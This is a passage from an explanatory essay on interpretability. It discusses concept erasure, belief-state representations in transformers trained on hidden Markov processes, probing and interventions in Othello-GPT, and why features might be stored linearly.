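where a and b are the two entries. This gives 2 for every plural and 0 for every singular. The model could depend completely on this information, although a linear probe would score at chance and erasure would have no effect.

The effect of removing a property also depends on the layer. By the last layer, a model may already have used the subject's grammatical number to raise the score of "are". Erasing number there leaves the higher score in place, but erasing it at an earlier layer might change the verb. Researchers who claim that a model doesn't need a property should therefore say at which layers they removed it.

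Later layers can also restore what researchers remove. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports this in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times in a row. When the researchers removed the direction for a concept in the prompt during the second pass only, none of Ouro's answers changed. The later passes had reconstructed the concept from the rest of the activation. A broader removal changed 29% of the answers. When the researchers removed ten directions instead of one, the later passes couldn't fully restore the activation.

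Ordinary transformers don't repeat their layers, but they can probably compensate in a similar way. In the experiment with 90 questions, swapping only the remainder of a concept's direction still changed some answers, and most of this effect disappeared when the researchers held the lens part fixed. Later layers must have used the remainder to write the new concept into the lens part. They could presumably rebuild a deleted concept in the same way, or retrieve it from an earlier word. To prevent this, a researcher can remove the concept at every later layer and every position, though each removal does more general damage to the model.

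A property may also matter for one task but not for another that seems to involve it just as much. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which a passage hinted at France without naming it, and Claude was asked either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the lens direction for "France" in the earlier relevant layers hardly affected naming, but it made Claude fail to avoid the word about five times as often. Someone who tested only naming would have concluded that the model didn't need the direction in those layers.

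Finally, averaging the loss over ordinary text can hide a large increase in rare contexts. Suppose a feature matters for one token in a thousand, and removing it raises the loss there by 3 bits, which divides the probability of the correct token by eight. The average loss rises by only 0.003 bits per token, which could easily be less than the effect of removing a random direction. Accuracy can be even less sensitive, since it doesn't change at all if the probability of the correct word falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and that word remains the most likely. A researcher testing whether a model needs grammatical number should therefore compare the loss on verbs, especially those that follow a misleading noun such as "cabinet", with the loss on words where number makes no difference.

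## Does predicting text require abstract features?

The erasure experiments show what particular trained models depend on, but showing that the task itself requires abstract features takes an argument that covers every possible predictor. The usual argument is that unstated facts, such as the author's mood or the position of the pieces in a chess game, affect which words come next. Earlier words are evidence about these facts, so a predictor that keeps track of the facts should do better than one that doesn't.

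### A process with two hidden states

We can check this exactly on a made-up process that writes only the letters "a" and "b" and is always in one of two hidden states. State A produces "a" with probability 0.9, and state B does so with probability 0.2. After each letter, the process switches states with probability 0.2. Such a process is called a hidden Markov model. The best predictor tracks the probability that the process is in state A. Researchers call this probability a belief, without implying anything about minds.

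Suppose the belief starts at 0.5 and the first letter is "a". By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

The state may then switch, so the belief for the next step is

0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.69,

and the probability that the next letter is "a" is

0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Repeating the calculation gives a probability of 0.72 after "aa" and 0.60 after "ba". A predictor that looks only at the last letter must give the same probability in both cases, and its best choice is 0.68. The best possible prediction therefore requires remembering more than one letter. But after an "a", remembering the letter before it lowers the loss by only about 0.01 bits on average.

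A predictor can treat two histories alike if they lead to the same belief, because that belief determines the probabilities for everything that follows. An optimal predictor has to distinguish histories whose beliefs give different probabilities for later text, even when the probabilities for the next letter are the same. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give an example that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that a random digit comes next, followed by 0. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the reader doesn't yet know the position in the cycle. A predictor that kept only the probabilities for the next digit would treat these cases alike and predict the following digit less accurately.

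It is a theorem that a recurrent network can predict as well as possible only if the single state it carries forward contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens and recompute this information when it is needed. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, so they tested whether it holds.

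### Beliefs in the residual stream

The researchers trained small transformers, with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, on sequences generated by processes with known hidden states. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces sequences of three letters. A belief about the current state is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an optimal predictor reaches after different sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales.

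Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to these beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the histories recovered the pattern on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map can't produce a fractal from just any activations.

In Mess3, however, the next-letter probabilities determine the belief, so the fractal could just reflect those probabilities. A second process avoids this problem. It generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. An optimal predictor of this process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit and differ only in their predictions for later bits. The network represented these differences too, since the distances between its activations,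 after the linear map, matched the distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) far better than the distances between next-bit probabilities (0.31).

This evidence is weaker in one respect, because the researchers could recover the full set of beliefs only from all the layers together, and a regression with several times as many inputs fits more easily. They also didn't change any activations, so the study tests only whether the beliefs can be decoded. The task doesn't require the linear layout either. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly in its activations.

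Later studies examined how a transformer could compute such beliefs. The formula above updates the belief one letter at a time, but attention processes all the earlier letters in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads carry out a partial Bayesian update that can be done in parallel. By adding the constraint of parallel processing to the equations for optimal prediction, they could predict the attention pattern and the shape of the activations in detail.

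Real text has far too many hidden causes for a model to store a probability for every combination of them. Ten independent yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, so a joint belief about them takes 1,023 numbers, while ten separate beliefs take only ten. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that storing beliefs separately loses no information when the properties are independent given the context, and predicts that each belief will have its own subspace at right angles to the others. This is the closest the theory comes to predicting separate abstract features. Small transformers trained on independent factors roughly follow the prediction. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) finds that the subspaces for several changing properties can overlap in pretrained models, perhaps because properties of real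 text are rarely independent.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of the argument uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the square of each move, such as "E6", so anyone using it to tell which moves are legal has to work out the colours of the discs.

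In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of 20 million random legal Othello games. They gave it no rules or information about the board's layout. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorized the games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, and that copy had an error rate of 0.02%.

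They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the 27% they mislabelled on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer mislabelled only 1.7% on Othello-GPT but about 25% on the untrained network, so their accuracy must have come mostly from what Othello-GPT had learned rather than from the probe itself.

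Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the activations until the probe's output gave a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, whereas the original predictions would have averaged 2.68. The intervention worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. A memorized list of games would not include these boards, so this is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from something like a board.

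*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the representation is linear, and that Li and colleagues had concluded otherwise because they labelled discs by colour. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Since the turn changes with each move, a direction that means "black" at one move means "white" at the next, and a linear probe for colour can't use it. Linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy with the labels "black", "white" and "empty", and 99.6% with "mine", "yours" and "empty".

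Interventions also became simpler. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" at every layer changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier method had, with 0.10 errors per position. The new labels suit the task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. It would have been wrong to conclude from the first probe's failure that the board had no linear representation.

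*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello also learned the layout of the board.

### Local rules instead of a whole board

A network can represent most of the board correctly without computing it in a unified way. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where all 64 squares first became readable with the layer where the predicted moves first became correct. From about halfway through a game, the moves often became correct at an earlier layer, even when the test required only the squares that make the legal moves legal. The researchers suspect that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

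Editing the board still changed the predictions in the second half of games, with 0.11 errors per position against 1.99 without the edit. So the network seems to have more than one way to predict moves. The board probes also became less accurate near the end. This fits what the task requires, because once few squares are left, the colour of many discs can no longer affect any move, and a network can stop tracking them without predicting less accurately.

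*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, describes neurons that apply many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. Enough of these rules together would reconstruct the board almost correctly in ordinary games, but they could fail on unusual positions that a general procedure would handle.

A model can predict accurately and still track the underlying state poorly, so Vafa, Chen and colleagues proposed stricter tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should recognize continuations that are valid after only one of them. The team trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street maps implied by their output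 contained many impossible streets, and their routes got worse when the team forced detours. On Othello, a model trained on random games did well on these tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly.

The difference between the two Othello networks makes sense given the games they were trained on. Random games reach a wide range of positions, so rules that work only in common situations lead to more prediction errors. Expert games cover fewer positions, and there were also far fewer of them, about 140,000.

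A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also led by Vafa, trained transformers to predict the orbits of planets. They did this well, but when they were trained further to predict forces, their results didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. This is consistent with the argument from optimal prediction. Predicting where a planet will be next requires its position, its velocity and the shape of its orbit, but not a concept of force. The task requires the distinctions that affect the predictions, and these may not include the concept a scientist would use to explain the orbit.

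### Features that the task doesn't need

A model can also encode a property that its task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense or the number of the subject couldn't help with the judgement. Probes could still read the property well above chance, even when the researchers had distributed it in the data at random.

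Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. The vectors for "walks" and "walked" differ in a way that reflects tense before the network is trained to compare sentences. The network copies this difference into its later layers, and its training doesn't penalize this. Networks built from pretrained parts can therefore contain features that were useful only for an earlier task.

Even random weights preserve some information about the input. On the untrained Othello network, linear probes labelled about 73% of the squares correctly, while labelling every square "empty" would give about 53%. Probes can also exploit correlations between features. If texts that mention dates are mostly in the past tense, a probe for tense can do fairly well by using a feature for dates.

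These networks learned to compare sentences. The same test is harder to set up for next-word prediction, because almost any property of a text might slightly improve a guess about some later word. In the erasure tests, phrase boundaries came close to being a property that BERT represented but did not use for prediction, although BERT may have used them in earlier layers.

### Why features might be linear

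Even if a task requires a distinction, a model could store it in any form that later layers can decode. One explanation for linear storage begins with the output layer. A model computes each logit as the dot product of the final activation h with the vector for that token. Leaving aside the rescaling before the output matrix, the odds of "are" against "is" therefore satisfy

log(p("are") / p("is")) = (u_are − u_is) · h,

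where u_are and u_is are the output vectors for the two words. Suppose that a plural subject multiplies these odds by 100 in every context. Then changing the subject from singular to plural has to change the dot product by log 100, or about 4.6, whether the sentence is about keys or kings. So a model that predicts well has to represent this contrast linearly at the last layer.

But the equation fixes only one component of the change. The rest of the activation could change differently in every sentence, and then no single direction would fully describe "plural". In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study this problem in a simplified model of language, where hidden on-or-off concepts determine the next token. They show that the usual training objective and gradient descent's bias towards some of the many solutions that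 fit the data together favour one consistent direction per concept.

The theory explains more about the last layer than about the middle ones, where researchers find most abstract features. It also assumes that language comes from separate concepts, which is close to assuming the kind of features it is meant to explain. In real English, the effect of a plural subject also varies from verb to verb.

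For earlier layers, Nanda and colleagues suggest only that linear storage makes features easy for neurons to read, and leave a full explanation to future work.

### From artificial sequences to ordinary text

The networks in the Mess3 and Othello studies were trained only on the process being studied. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters, all trained on ordinary data. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model and trained linear probes on the activations for the last 5,000. For 40 processes, chosen partly because the models could predict them well, the best probes predicted the optimal beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

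These high scores partly reflect a simple record of the latest letters. The researchers also ran the models on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before. In three of the four families of processes, activations from these simpler sequences still gave surprisingly high scores for the full process's beliefs. But activations from the full process usually scored higher, by roughly the margin the theory predicts.

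The interventions are better evidence. Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief in the last ten activations with one from a different history. In the last third of the layers, this made the model's predictions match the new belief about as well as its normal predictions matched the true one. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But changing the belief also changes the probabilities for the next letter, and the model may use only those. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

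A pretrained model can therefore track a hidden state in strings of random letters, but these aren't ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden state to readable English. He had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while he steered it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions at a time. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on these documents.

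A linear probe on this transformer identified the active direction for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer given both the ring and Gemma's exact probabilities. The transformer also learned something about the ring's order, which fitted its average activations best among the 2,520 possible ways to arrange eight states in a circle. In a transformer trained on documents where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, the ring's order fitted no better than a typical order.

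Jerpelea's other control also shows a model encoding something it didn't need for prediction. He trained a transformer on text that Gemma had written without steering, so the training data had no hidden state. A probe could still predict the state better than chance, probably because the eight directions correspond to features that also occur in normal text. A probe's success in a model trained on ordinary text can therefore overstate how much the model learned about a particular hidden cause.

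The general argument applies to natural text, since a predictor that ignores a hidden cause makes worse predictions whenever that cause changes what comes next. The detailed results apply less directly. In Othello, one wrong disc can make a predicted move illegal, and the network had 20 million games with exact rules to learn from. In ordinary text, tracking a hidden cause may improve predictions by only a small fraction of a bit per token, and a model with limited capacity can track only some of the huge number of causes. Shai and colleagues accept that a model of natural language could store its beliefs only in compressed form, and their theory doesn't yet predict what it would leave out. Grammatical number is probably kept, because verbs are common and mistakes in number make predictions much worse. For a property such as the truth of a statement, the argument depends on how much tracking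 it improves predictions in real text, which can't be measured using games.
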